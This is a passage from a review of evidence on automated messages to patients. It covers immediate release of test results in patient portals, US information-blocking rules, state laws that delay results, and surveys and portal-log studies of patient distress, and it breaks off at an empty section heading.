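# What Studies of Automated Patient Communication Show About Machine-Written Messages to Vulnerable People

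## How automated messages reach patients and benefit claimants

Automated patient communication means sending people messages about their health, bills or benefits that nobody wrote for them individually. A computer system selects the text, fills in details from a record or sends the message, and often does all three. Hospitals, insurers and benefit agencies rely on it because they send far more messages than their staff could write. Most are harmless, like a dentist's reminder, but some deliver news of a cancer finding, a debt or the loss of someone's income. Researchers, courts and public inquiries have examined when such messages cause distress. Large language models, programs that produce new text in response to an instruction, now draft some of these messages, and it is unclear how far the older evidence applies to those drafts.

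Patients and claimants receive three kinds of automated message. Test results reach people through a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients see their records and exchange messages with their clinic. Appointment and billing notices go out by text, email, phone or post, and recipients are expected to act on them, for example by coming in on Tuesday or paying $140 by the end of the month. A benefit notice is a letter or online message stating a decision about public benefits, such as an approval, a termination or a debt, and it often starts the period for filing an appeal. A mistaken termination can leave a household without money for rent before anyone corrects it, a more serious harm than the morning a confusing reminder may waste.

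### A result on a Friday evening

Most of these messages start from a template, fixed text with blanks that a system fills from a record. For example, after a patient has a routine blood test to check her kidneys, the system might fill the blanks with details from her record.

At 6.40 on Friday evening, the laboratory finalises the patient's result, and the new entry in her record triggers the steps that follow. Her filtration rate, an estimate of how well the kidneys clean the blood, is 41. The laboratory's normal range starts at 60, so the software marks the result abnormal, using arithmetic and not medical opinion. Novant Health's *When test results outpace care* (2026), an advocacy paper from an American hospital system, reproduces a child's cholesterol panel that the clinician called excellent, although several values were marked abnormal because they were healthier than the typical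 range.

A release rule then determines whether Ruth can see the result yet. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* (Bell, Pipito and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. Under "immediate release", a report appears in the portal as soon as clinicians can open it. Under "manual release", clinicians can see the report, but the patient cannot until a clinician presses a button. Other systems mix the two. Ontada's *Texas Practices*, a software vendor's guide, describes a portal that holds certain results until 72 hours have passed or a clinician signs off. Ruth's clinic uses immediate release for all blood tests.

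A second rule matches the event to a template. The template for "new laboratory result" has a greeting, blanks for the first name and clinic, and an invitation to log in. Ruth would get the same words if her kidneys were healthy. The system sends the message by text, her preferred channel, at 6.43 because nobody has set quiet hours. She logs in on the bus and finds a number in red with no explanation.

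Then Ruth tries to answer, but the text came from a number that doesn't accept replies. The portal has a message button, but it leads to a shared inbox that the nurses won't open until eight on Monday, about 61 hours away. The clinic's phone plays a recording that tells callers to ring the emergency number in an emergency, and she doesn't know whether this is one.

The trouble that evening came from the message's timing, its wording, and the lack of a working way to reach someone who could explain or correct it, not from a malfunction. A button that leads to an unread inbox does little to help the recipient reach such a person.

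Billing and benefits systems both use rules to select prewritten text. Once a balance is more than thirty days old, the billing system selects the second-reminder template. When a decision is entered in a claimant's file, its reason code determines which paragraph goes into the notice. If the code is wrong, the claimant gets a grammatical, official letter about something that never happened.

### Templates and AI drafts

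An AI draft is a message written by a large language model, whether or not a person checks it before it goes out. The model works from an instruction and parts of the record, and writes new text each time. Unlike a template with two blanks, it could explain to Ruth what a filtration rate is, note that last year's figure was 44 so little has changed, and suggest avoiding ibuprofen until her doctor calls. But it could also misread last year's figure as 74 and describe a sudden decline just as fluently.

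Templates and AI drafts fail in different ways. An error in a template reaches everyone whose record meets the rule, but one correction fixes it for all of them. An error in an AI draft may appear in one message and not the next, so nobody can approve the wording in advance. The obvious safeguard is human review, in which a staff member reads each draft and edits or rejects it where needed. The choice between templates and AI drafts doesn't affect when messages are sent or whether a nurse is available to read replies on a Saturday.

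### Who is vulnerable

Vulnerable people here means people whose situation makes a message harder to bear or to act on. Illness, poverty, past anxiety, low literacy or limited command of the language can all make people vulnerable, and people move in and out of vulnerability. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British research charity, makes the same point in its evidence to a parliamentary committee, *Money and Mental Health's submission to the Work and Pensions Committee's inquiry*, where it prefers "people in vulnerable situations" to "vulnerable claimants".

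Novant Health's main case is Minnie Hughes, who was 56 in 2023, ran marathons and taught fitness classes. No record system would have marked her as fragile. Her breast biopsy result reached the portal on a Saturday, during a family holiday. Staff had told her that it would probably appear there before anyone phoned, and that she could choose whether to look. She looked, couldn't make sense of the report, and texted it to her niece, a nurse, who told her that she had cancer.

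Senders can't rely on a list of vulnerable people, because over a third of people with a common mental disorder have never had a diagnosis, according to the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, so there is often nothing in the file to trigger gentler treatment. The charity also reports that three-quarters of people with mental health problems struggle with at least one channel of communication, while most British benefits offer claimants few channels to choose from. Ross, Salmi and Lin (2026) write in *Don't Worry, We'll Call You* that patient portal users with limited English, poor internet access, cognitive impairment or high anxiety may be the least able to interpret a test result without an explanation and the least likely to find the setting that turns alerts off.

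### What the Information Blocking Rule requires

In the United States, the Information Blocking Rule mainly determines whether Ruth's clinic could lawfully have held the result until Monday. The rule, in force since April 2021 under the 21st Century Cures Act, prohibits health care providers, record-software companies, and others from interfering with access to electronic health information.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office responsible for the rule, says that providers have no duty to make information available unasked but must respond promptly once a patient requests it (*Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results*, 2021). Many people, and Novant Health, describe the rule more broadly, as an order to publish every result at once. In practice, what providers must do depends largely on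 what counts as a request. According to ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021), it is likely interference if a patient logs in and a result that the provider already has is missing, for any length of time. A policy of holding laboratory results so that a clinician can read them first or phone the patient is also likely interference.

Hospitals don't know when a patient will log in, so the safe course is to post everything as soon as it is final. Bell and colleagues call this a choice that health systems made because it is a simple way to comply, and the text of the rule supports that reading. But Novant Health describes the pressure hospitals feel more accurately, since a clinic with a general policy of waiting would have a hard time defending it.

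The rule has exceptions, set out in *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests* in the eCFR, the federal government's online copy of its regulations. Several concern practical obstacles such as security threats, system maintenance and requests that a provider cannot feasibly meet. The one that sounds most relevant to distress is a narrow exception for preventing harm. A clinician who has treated the patient must normally judge the case individually, and the delay must be no broader than the risk requires. ONC's *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a "blanket" several day delay* (2021) says it would not. When patients ask for their own results, only danger to someone's life or physical safety usually counts, according to ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize*. Emotional harm can count when a patient's representative asks for the record,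 or when the record refers to another person. The prospect of a distressing weekend can't justify keeping Ruth's own kidney result from her.

Providers have more freedom to delay a result when the patient asks them to. Such a delay is probably not interference, according to ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release* (2022). It helps if the provider and patient agree on a period or a condition, such as three days or until the clinician has read the report, and the provider sticks to it. A related privacy exception covers a patient's request not to share information, as long as the provider did not improperly encourage the request.

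At the Pennsylvania hospitals, genetic counsellors ask patients how they want to get the result. The hospitals removed the preset "immediate" option from their ordering screen, so whoever places the order has to record an actual choice. Such offers seem to be uncommon. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed a 2024 national survey of 6,045 adults with recent test results. About 58% had seen a result in the portal before hearing from a clinician, but only 28% said anyone had let them decide whether they wanted that. Another 19% didn't know, so some patients may not have noticed an offer. Most patients say they prefer immediate release, but this general preference is a poor guide to how a particular patient wants to get a biopsy result.

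The rule's treatment of test results did not change in late 2026. In October, ONC issued *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that cuts certification requirements for record software. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the office had postponed its decisions on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, welcomed the delay. According to the law firm McDermott, the postponed proposals would have narrowed the grounds for refusing requests.

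A separate privacy rule followed in November. It sets a 15-day deadline for answering patients' requests for their records (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The old limit was 30 days, and providers have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The deadline applies to formal requests and does not permit clinics to keep a finished result out of the portal for 15 days.

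### State laws that hold results back

ONC also considers a delay unlikely to be interference if a provider needs it to comply with state law and keeps it no longer than necessary. Several legislatures have relied on this position to pass laws that delay test results. Kentucky and California did so in 2022, and the American Medical Association's *States move to give patients more control over test results* reports that Kentucky's law gives physicians 72 hours with results that could indicate a fatal diagnosis. Tennessee has a similar law, according to the College of American Pathologists (CAP), and CAP's *Montana enacts 72-hour test result delay* describes a mandatory hold in Montana.

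Since September 2025, Texas has required a hold on pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and on tests that may reveal a genetic marker. Virginia's governor signed a law with much the same scope in April 2026, but CAP's *Virginia's EHR law* describes it as permitting a 72-hour delay, with earlier release if the patient consents or would benefit. If Virginia only permits the delay, a hospital there has a weaker claim that state law required it to wait. Colorado's Senate passed a bill for a hold of three business days, also in April, and a House committee took it up in May (Colorado General Assembly, *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care*, 2026).

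The Texas law would not help Ruth. The law firm Reed Smith reads it as leaving tests for severe kidney or liver disease under the ordinary federal requirement. Even for a biopsy, the length of the delay depends on how a state counts days. Texas holds a result until the third calendar day after it is final, so a patient whose report is final on Friday sees it on Monday, and the clinic has the weekend and perhaps a few hours to phone first. Under the Colorado bill, which counts three business days, the patient would see it on Wednesday.

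### How researchers measure distress

The simplest method is to ask a single question, as did a 2023 survey of American portal users that Ross and colleagues discuss. It asked whether reading a result before a clinician contacted them had made them more worried. Among people with abnormal results, 403 of 2,442 (16.5%) said it had, compared with 294 of 5,918 (5.0%) among those with normal results.

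Studies often express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds were about 0.20 in the first group (403 to 2,039) and about 0.05 in the second (294 to 5,624). The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The raw counts give a ratio of about 3.8. The published figure is 2.71, presumably because the researchers' model adjusted for other differences between the groups. Its 99% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.96 to 3.74, which excludes 1.

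The same survey also asked about pre-test counselling, a conversation when a test is ordered about what the result may show and how it will arrive. The odds ratio for worry was 0.70, with an interval from 0.31 to 1.59, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. Ross and colleagues point out that the question allowed only a yes or no answer, so it did not distinguish a thorough talk from a passing remark.

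A single question also can't show whether people were distressed by the news or by how they received it. Ross and colleagues distinguish serious findings, which will upset people whoever delivers them, from the avoidable problem of not knowing what a phrase means or when anyone will call. Researchers can only distinguish the two kinds of distress by comparing people who got similar news in different ways.

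Longer questionnaires measure feelings more reliably but cover different periods. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) has twenty items on how anxious a person feels right now and twenty on how anxious they generally are, each set scored from 20 to 80. The PHQ-8 covers how often eight symptoms of depression have troubled someone over the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 24. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. On both, 10 is a common threshold for symptoms that deserve attention. The first part of the STAI could register how Ruth felt on Friday night if she filled it in that evening. Her GAD-7 score two weeks later might barely change, and a low score then wouldn't show that the evening had been easy.

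Many trials of reminders and bills measure none of this. They count who attended or who paid, which senders want to know and which is cheap to collect. But someone may pay a bill the day it arrives because the letter was clear, or because it frightened them too much to query a charge they didn't owe. Someone may miss an appointment because they dreaded it, couldn't afford the bus fare, or had their reminder sent to an old number.

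## What patients report when results arrive before a clinician calls

The evidence usually cited that patients like seeing their results immediately comes from *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of Ross and colleagues' numbers on worry. In May 2022 the researchers emailed patients of four academic medical centres, in California, Colorado, Texas and Tennessee, who had opened a result in the portal during the first year of the Information Blocking Rule. Of the 43,380 people emailed, 8,139 replied. Asked whether they wanted to keep receiving results as soon as they were available, even if their clinician hadn't reviewed them, 95.7% said yes, as did 95.3% of those with abnormal results.

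Of the patients who saw a result before hearing from a clinician, 45.9% felt less worried afterwards and 7.5% felt more worried. Increased worry was more common after abnormal results than after normal ones (16.5% against 5.0%). Those percentages are best read as approximate, because the published counts behind them add up to 8,360 people, which is more than answered the survey. But the gap is about the same for blood tests alone (16.0% against 4.0%) and for imaging (17.5% against 5.8%).

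The respondents were not typical patients. They had all used the portal to see a result, three of the four centres recruited from registries of people who had already agreed to hear about research, and over a third had a master's degree or doctorate. Also, 87% said a clinician had contacted them about the result, before or after they looked, so most were approving a system in which a person also got in touch.

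Some coverage of the survey also made a claim about pre-test counselling that the data don't support. In a press release for a Boston hospital, *Patients Overwhelmingly Prefer Immediate Access to Test Results*, Mitchell (2023) wrote that counselling "was linked to reduced worry among patients with abnormal results", and Harvard Gazette's *Patients prefer bad news to no news* (2023) repeated it. Counselled patients did report less worry at two of the four centres, with odds ratios of 0.47 and 0.64, but the pooled odds ratio of 0.70 was not statistically significant. Results differed between the centres, and four centres are too few to show how much such results vary from place to place. Steitz and colleagues also tested whether counselling mattered more to people with abnormal results, and did not find that it did. Bryan Steitz described the finding correctly in ONC's *New Study Shows Patients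 Prefer Immediate Access to Test Results*, an interview with three of the researchers.

The question was a weak test of counselling anyway, since it asked whether a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test before ordering it. About 92% said yes, which left only 478 people to compare them with. A doctor who says "let's check your kidneys" has explained the reason, but Ruth would still not know that she might get the result on a Friday evening, or what a result of 41 would mean.

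### Worry before and after looking

A newer and larger survey, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, depends less on what patients remember. From September to November 2025, Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026, *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*) added questions to the feedback form that the hospital sends patients after a visit. They used hospital records to confirm that each person had opened a result in the previous 45 days and to check whether any result was abnormal. The final sample had 13,898 patients.

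While waiting for their results, 28.0% of patients had been somewhat, very or extremely worried. After looking at the results, most felt better or no different, and 4.6% (629 people) felt more anxious. Patients who had been more anxious during the wait had about twice the odds of feeling worse afterward (odds ratio 2.02, 95% interval 1.89 to 2.16). However, they described the wait after seeing the result, and people who have just had bad news may remember the wait as worse than it was. People aged 80 or over had less than half the odds of feeling worse compared with people under 35.

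Abnormal results made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.96 to 1.43), which seems to contradict the 2023 survey. The most likely explanation is that the two studies defined "abnormal" differently. In 2023 patients themselves said whether their result was normal, and those who found a result frightening may have been more likely to call it abnormal. At Vanderbilt the label came from the record, which counted a sodium level one point outside the range as abnormal, just as it did a result showing kidney failure. Two-thirds of the patients there had at least one abnormal result within 45 days.

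Having a test on the hospital's list of sensitive tests didn't predict anxiety either, but the list was so broad that 89% of the patients had had at least one. Tests on the list that could diagnose cancer were associated with higher odds of feeling worse (odds ratio 1.55, interval 1.13 to 2.10). For a patient at average risk, that would mean a chance of about 7%, up from 4.6%. This is an average that includes people whose biopsies were clear, so the share could be much higher among those who read on the portal that they had cancer.

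88.3% of people still planned to look at their next results immediately, 5.6% planned to wait for a clinician, and the rest weren't sure. Even among those whose anxiety had risen, 79.5% planned to look immediately.

Only 4.6% of surveyed patients felt more anxious after viewing their results, but at scale that could be thousands of people. The median patient had received six tests. At six results each, a million results would belong to about 167,000 patients, of whom roughly 7,700 would feel more anxious. The number of viewings that caused anxiety would be between about 7,700 and 46,000, depending on whether one result or all six made each of these patients more anxious.

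Neither number can be applied to patients in general. Only 19.6% of the forms came back. Of the patients in the analysis, 127 (0.9%) had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and 125 (0.9%) had a main language other than English. Even if every Medicaid patient had felt worse, the overall figure would have risen only from 4.6% to about 5.5%. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many poor patients were distressed, and a clinic that mainly serves them shouldn't rely on it. The figure also excludes anyone who was too frightened to open the result.

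In *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, Higashi, Repasky and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 residents of a poorer part of Dallas, including some of the kinds of people missing from the Vanderbilt study. Most were over 60, and 11 were Black. Many found waiting for the clinician worse than getting the result, even a bad one. A patient with late-stage cancer wanted bad news by phone, "because I can't talk to MyChart", the portal. Everyone interviewed spoke English and had a smartphone or fairly reliable internet access, so this study also leaves out people with the least access.

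### Patients who would not look first again

Bell and colleagues found what looks like the opposite at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. They surveyed 153 patients who had taken a genetic test for inherited cancer risk. A genetic counsellor had let each patient choose between seeing the result immediately and hearing it from a clinician. Of the 113 who chose immediate release, only 20 said they would want to see the result of another such test first, with no clinician's review or explanation. All 40 who chose to hear from a clinician said they would do so again.

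Of the 113 patients, 61 were judging from experience, having seen the report before they heard from a clinician. The other 52 heard from a clinician first, because the counsellors tried to phone every patient, whatever the patient had chosen. Of the 61 who saw the report alone, 13 (21%) would do so again, hardly different from the 18% in the whole group.

Some comments suggest why. One patient panicked on reading the word "positive", though the variant was not the one the patient had feared most, which was for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. Among people with a positive result, 6 of 12 who saw it alone felt a good or great deal of anxiety, compared with 3 of 14 who heard from a clinician, but with so few patients the difference could easily be chance.

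How the researchers sorted the answers matters more. They counted a portal result that comes with a clinician's message as clinician involvement, and 51 of the 113 patients wanted that option. Another 36 wanted a phone call. The counsellors had usually offered a choice between immediate release and a call, and had not routinely offered the message. It's quite possible that many patients had picked the portal to avoid waiting for a call, then switched when they saw a better option on a list. If we count by where patients wanted to read their result, up to 71 of the 113 still wanted the portal. The number may be lower because patients could tick more than one option.

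The study has other limits. Only 11.2% of the patients invited completed the survey, and most respondents were white and had a degree. The finding about the message is still useful because the larger surveys did not ask about this option.

### Why 96% and 18% can both be right

Steitz and colleagues asked patients whether they wanted to keep immediate release, Suresh and colleagues asked what they would do the next time a result appeared, and Bell and colleagues asked how they would like to learn a result and offered more ways of doing it. The same patient could easily be in the majority in all three studies if she likes getting results quickly, would look at a result that was available, and would prefer that it came with a note from someone who had read it.

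Patients will also look at results they would have preferred not to find. *Patient discourses on real-time access to test results via hospital portals* (Hulter, Weggelaar-Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports on 28 interviews in the Netherlands. One patient with a bladder tumour first said it would be better to wait for the physician, since seeing the result alone would only add to the anxiety. Later in the interview, the patient admitted that they would probably look out of curiosity if the result was in the portal. A patient's plan to look at once is therefore weak evidence that they are happy to look without help.

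Many of the Penn patients wanted the result and a message together, but adding a message will nearly always delay the result, because somebody has to read the report before writing about it. Bell and colleagues didn't ask how long patients would wait. These patients are close to the 96% if they would wait only an hour, but closer to the legislators who want results held back if they would wait three days.

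The kind of test also matters. About three-quarters of the respondents in 2023 had had blood tests, and under 3% had had genetic tests. Preferences shift when surveys ask about grave illness. Bell and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of over 8,000 patients in which 57% found it acceptable to get a strep test result through a portal, but only 17% said the same of a cancer test. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 patients that year and reported in *Refining rules on data release can prevent harm to patients* that 65% wanted to speak to a physician before getting life-changing results. According to Cancer Health, a news site for people with cancer, 75% of patients in another survey would rather learn of a cancer diagnosis directly from their physician. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes the same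 pattern, including among parents of children with cancer, who wanted to hear about abnormal results from the child's doctor.

Catherine DesRoches, who co-wrote the 2023 survey, argued in the interview with ONC that earlier surveys had asked people to imagine bad news, and that people who have received it this way often find that it was all right. This is a fair objection to the American Medical Association's survey. It is weaker against the Penn study, where 61 people had received bad news this way and most still wanted to hear from a clinician next time. Bad news is also rare, so a survey about real experience mostly reaches people whose results were fine. The disagreement is probably small for routine blood tests and real for cancer and genetic tests.

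### Understanding a result without help

In the national survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 66% of people who had seen test results before hearing from a clinician said they understood the results, and what they meant for their care, well or very well. But 89% found the information in their portal easy to understand in general, and the same share said that clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted people who understood a result "fairly well" as not understanding it, but counted people who found the portal "somewhat" easy as finding it easy.

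This survey was sent out on paper and online, in English and Spanish, so it reached people the hospital surveys missed. Of the patients most confident with technology, 77% understood their results, compared with 53% of the least confident. Among people who had read a result, education made no clear difference to understanding. Patients with a recent cancer diagnosis were somewhat more likely than others to see results before a clinician called, but only 27% recalled being offered a choice about this, compared with 28% of other patients.

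These are patients' own opinions of how well they understood, which can be wrong. Bell and colleagues compared patients' answers with their actual reports. About nine in ten named their result correctly, whether they had first seen it alone or heard it from a clinician. But most of those who had first seen it alone had talked to a counsellor by the time they answered, so the similar rates don't show that they understood it without help. Of 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance, a genetic change whose effect on cancer risk isn't yet known, 7 believed their result was negative. They might have felt reassured, and a survey that measured only worry would then record a good outcome.

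### When patients can set the delay themselves

Since October 2020, a teaching hospital in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, has let patients decide how long the portal should wait before showing their results. They can choose 1, 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, or never. Patients who pick a number of days are asked whether they realise they may see the result before speaking to a clinician. In *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 4,592 patients over about six months.

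For laboratory results, 76.9% chose one day, the shortest delay on offer. Another 19.9% chose a week, and 20 people chose never, so nearly a quarter wanted more than the minimum wait. At Vanderbilt, only 5.6% planned to wait for a clinician, and in the 2023 survey, 2.6% said no to immediate release. The groups differ in many ways, and the Dutch figures cover only people who used the setting. But people may be more likely to request a delay when it takes one click than to object to the present system in a survey.

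For scans and pathology, 94.8% chose the shortest delay available, which was seven days. The hospital set that minimum so that clinicians could talk to patients first. Hulter and colleagues conclude that most patients want results as soon as possible, but someone who wanted a biopsy result the same evening and someone who was glad of a week would both have chosen seven days. The figure shows only that few people want to wait longer than a week.

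Only 43 patients changed their setting, mostly to a shorter delay. One man lengthened his, then changed it back because the wait kept him in suspense. Another patient had seen a value marked in red, searched the internet for it and found nothing that made sense. He decided he would rather trust the doctor and wait. The researchers interviewed seven of the 43, and four of those couldn't remember making the change, so the interviews are limited evidence of why patients changed the setting.

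### The case for immediate release

Robert Turer, an emergency medicine specialist who helped lead the 2023 survey, told ONC that the data belong to patients, who can use them to make decisions. He said that health care is complicated and clinicians sometimes miss things, so a patient who has seen an abnormal result can ask about it. Patients can also show their results to another hospital so that it doesn't have to repeat a test from two weeks before. DesRoches, who directs OpenNotes, a movement for letting patients read their clinical notes, said clinicians had predicted that the notes would upset and confuse patients, but most of what they feared never happened.

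The Dutch interviews by Hulter and colleagues include a good example of the safety argument. One participant saw low haemoglobin and signs of inflammation in their father's blood results, although the results had been reported as normal. The participant phoned the doctor, who checked and called back half an hour later to agree that the father needed medication.

Those who favour a delay can accept all of this and reply that it justifies giving patients every result, but not giving it to them immediately. If a clinic overlooks a scan, the patient can still catch the mistake after a three-day hold. The father's case was more urgent, but the Texas law wouldn't have held back an ordinary blood count. A patient can also hardly make decisions using a report she can't follow. About 57% of the 2023 respondents looked for more information after seeing a result, mostly online. The American College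 of Physicians' *Updating the Information Blocking Rule* warns that AI tools may now give patients a wrong interpretation at any time of night.

A hold can't easily address the distress of waiting. Liz Salmi, who with Ross and colleagues wrote the proposal on preparing patients, has lived with a malignant brain tumour for more than a decade. She would prefer to hear her scan results face to face from her oncologist, but when asked whether she'd wait 24 hours or longer for that, she writes, "Absolutely not." Over a quarter of the Vanderbilt patients were worried while they waited, and a compulsory hold lengthens the wait for all of them if nobody calls early.

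### The case for holding results back

The Texas Legislature's analysis of its 2025 bill argues that patients who learn of cancer by impersonal electronic means suffer more stress and confusion, and that some misread results a physician could have explained. The Texas Medical Association, in *New Law Allows Physicians to Help Patients Receive Their Medical News*, describes the law's three-day delay as time for doctors to read the report, call the patient and put the news in context. AMGA (2025), an association of medical groups, told federal officials that its members' patients had learned of cancers, miscarriages and infections from automatic notifications, and asked them to count mental and emotional harm as a reason to delay results.

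These organisations are right about distressing cases that the surveys tend to obscure. We can learn very little from an average over thousands of blood tests about how somebody feels when she reads one evening that she has stage 3 breast cancer, as Minnie Hughes did in the case that Novant Health describes. If such cases are rare, they barely change a percentage, however bad they are.

But their evidence consists largely of cases that people remember because they went badly. The American Medical Association called its own examples powerful but anecdotal, and ran its survey partly for that reason. None of the surveys randomly assigned patients to see results immediately or after a call, so they can't show how much distress a hold would prevent. A hold also doesn't require anyone to call. If the doctor is too busy to call during a three-day hold, the patient still reads the report alone when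 it ends.

The AMA says patients should be able to get information in the way they want, and presents state laws as a means to that. But a compulsory hold, which Hughes may have wanted, takes the choice away from Salmi. From July 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's bill would let a clinician release a cancer result early, but this helps only if the clinician knows the patient would like it. Asking each patient seems better than either general rule, and people on both sides say they favour it. Steitz told ONC that patients should have more control over release and notifications. The obstacle is partly technical. Richwine and colleagues say that, in their experience, most vendors' systems don't let patients set the timing for a particular test's results unless the hospital pays for special configuration or does the work itself.

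### Preparing patients when the test is ordered

Ross and colleagues propose to keep releasing results immediately but change what clinicians say beforehand. They think seeing a result alone distresses patients for three reasons: it may reveal a threat to their health, they don't know what it means or what comes next, and they can't control when it arrives. A conversation in advance could address the uncertainty and give patients back some control, though it can't change a finding such as "suspicious for tumor progression", the phrase in Salmi's own scan report.

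Their script has five steps. The clinician tells the patient that she may see the result before anyone can contact her, and that she can look at once or wait. If she wants to look, the clinician suggests a reliable website. The clinician then describes the best and worst cases and how the clinic would contact her in each, and finally asks what questions she has. A cholesterol test might need only a sentence of this, while a biopsy might need all of it. They also want portals to send different notifications for new test results and messages from the care team, so that a patient who has decided to wait can ignore the automatic result notification.

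In the Dutch interviews, one patient wanted staff to explain the portal before the tests and ask whether the patient would rather read the result or discuss it first. Others wanted smaller changes, such as a tick in the portal to show that a doctor had seen the result. DesRoches told ONC that some clinics already send a message when they order a test, saying that the patient may see the result first but the doctor will still call.

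Pre-test counselling made no significant difference in 2023, which counts against it. Hulter and colleagues suggest that explaining why a test is needed was the wrong focus, which is reasonable given how the question was worded. Counselling may still help, then, but this hasn't been shown. Ross and colleagues accept that it needs testing, and suggest measuring anxiety during the wait, the time until a clinician makes contact, and the number of messages patients send. Steitz and colleagues worry that the conversation takes time from staff who are already stretched.

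Preparing patients beforehand may not be enough. Every patient in the Penn study had seen a genetic counsellor before the test, which is far more preparation than most people get, and most of those who saw the result alone still wanted a clinician involved next time. Staff had prepared Hughes, too. The Penn conversations followed no script, so better ones might do more. But one patient wrote, "My genetic counselor warned me not to google, but I still did." The patient's father had died of pancreatic cancer, and the report seemed to show a dangerous mutation. The patient messaged the counsellor, who called within the hour to explain that the mutation wasn't significant.

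## What portal records show about reading, rereading and messaging

Portal software logs the time of each visit and the pages opened, so its records don't depend on who replies to a survey or what they remember. Researchers can see who opened a result, how soon, whether the clinician had opened it yet, how often the patient came back, and whether a message followed. If Ruth opened her kidney result at 6.50 on Friday, at nine and again at midnight, the log would show three visits, but not whether she was frightened, she was copying the number into a notebook, or her daughter was using her login.

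### How much sooner patients look

Vanderbilt stopped delaying the release of test results to patients in January 2021, a few months before the Information Blocking Rule took effect. It had previously held some types of result for one to 14 days. Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*, found that patients were the first to see 10.4% of these results before the change and 40.3% after it. The median number of messages patients sent within six hours of reading a result rose from 77.5 to 146 a day.

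Later papers from the same group describe this as a doubling of patients' messages, but the doubling applies only to messages sent soon after a patient opened a result that the hospital used to delay. The period after the change lasted under three months, and the period before it included the start of the pandemic, which increased portal messaging everywhere. Before the change, a patient whose doctor had phoned during the delay also had less reason to write after opening the result.

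Cancer patients' behaviour seems to have changed even more. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria and colleagues, May 2026) summarises a study by Bhalla and colleagues of about 44,000 of them. The median time to viewing fell from 77.0 hours to 6.4 hours after the rule, and by 2022 patients were opening 75% of laboratory results before their clinicians did. However, both times are measured from when a result reached the hospital's record, so the 77 hours include any time before patients were allowed to see it.

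In January 2022, the Mayo Clinic stopped holding radiology reports for 36 hours before releasing them, so its records can be used to separate the hospital's delay from the patient's. In *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found that before the change, outpatients opened a report a median of 4.9 hours after its release, or 40.9 hours after it was final. After the change, the median was 1.1 hours. Ending the hold therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement. It may also explain some of the rest, since a report finished at 2 p.m. would have reached the portal 36 hours later, at 2 a.m., when most patients were asleep.

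The Mayo study included only reports that patients opened within 24 hours of release, so it describes people who look promptly. Many patients take longer. In a study by Wood and colleagues that the review also covers, adults opened 22% of results within a day in 2020 and 31% in 2021.

Some patients who read their results early have staff nearby to ask about them. Turer, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Electronic Patient Portal Use Among Emergency Department Patients*, found that a growing share of patients at 36 American emergency departments read their results during the visit.

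The most recent large sample comes from Vanderbilt in 2024 and covers about a million results from common blood, urine and infection tests. Steitz, Guide and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* that when patients opened a result, they saw it before the clinician did 69.4% of the time. The figure is 57% if we include results that patients never opened. Neither figure measures how long patients had a result before the clinician saw it, which could have been ten minutes or a weekend.

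### Checking the portal while waiting

Patients also check the portal before their results are released. In *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*, Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2025) counted a "refresh" when someone opened the list of results after giving a sample but before its result was released, and left without reading any results. Vanderbilt patients refreshed at least once for 25.9% of the results they later viewed. In the most extreme 1% of cases, they refreshed 16 times or more.

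Some of the data suggest that patients refreshed because they were worried. They refreshed for 39.3% of highly sensitive results (those the hospital used to hold for 14 days, such as pathology reports), compared with 24.9% of routine ones. But people who refreshed had also had more tests ordered on the same day (6.8 on average, against 4.2), so they had more results to look for. The hospital also sent alerts about new results only to patients who asked for them, so many had no other way of finding out. The lack of alerts can't be the whole explanation, though, because patients who had turned alerts on were more likely to refresh often.

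Patients sent a message within 24 hours of reading 21.1% of the results they had refreshed the portal for, compared with 13.8% of the others. The chance of a message rose by about one percentage point with each extra refresh, and rose more for routine results than for sensitive ones. Steitz and colleagues suggest that refreshing may have more to do with the patient's attitudes than with the test.

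That is only partly convincing, since patients did refresh more for sensitive tests. The sensitive results were also unusual in that 91% belonged to women and 41% to people under 35. This suggests that many were cervical screening tests, and a normal screening result gives patients little to ask about. The researchers say that people who refresh might be worried, or might be taking an active part in their care.

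### Adding an explanation to the result

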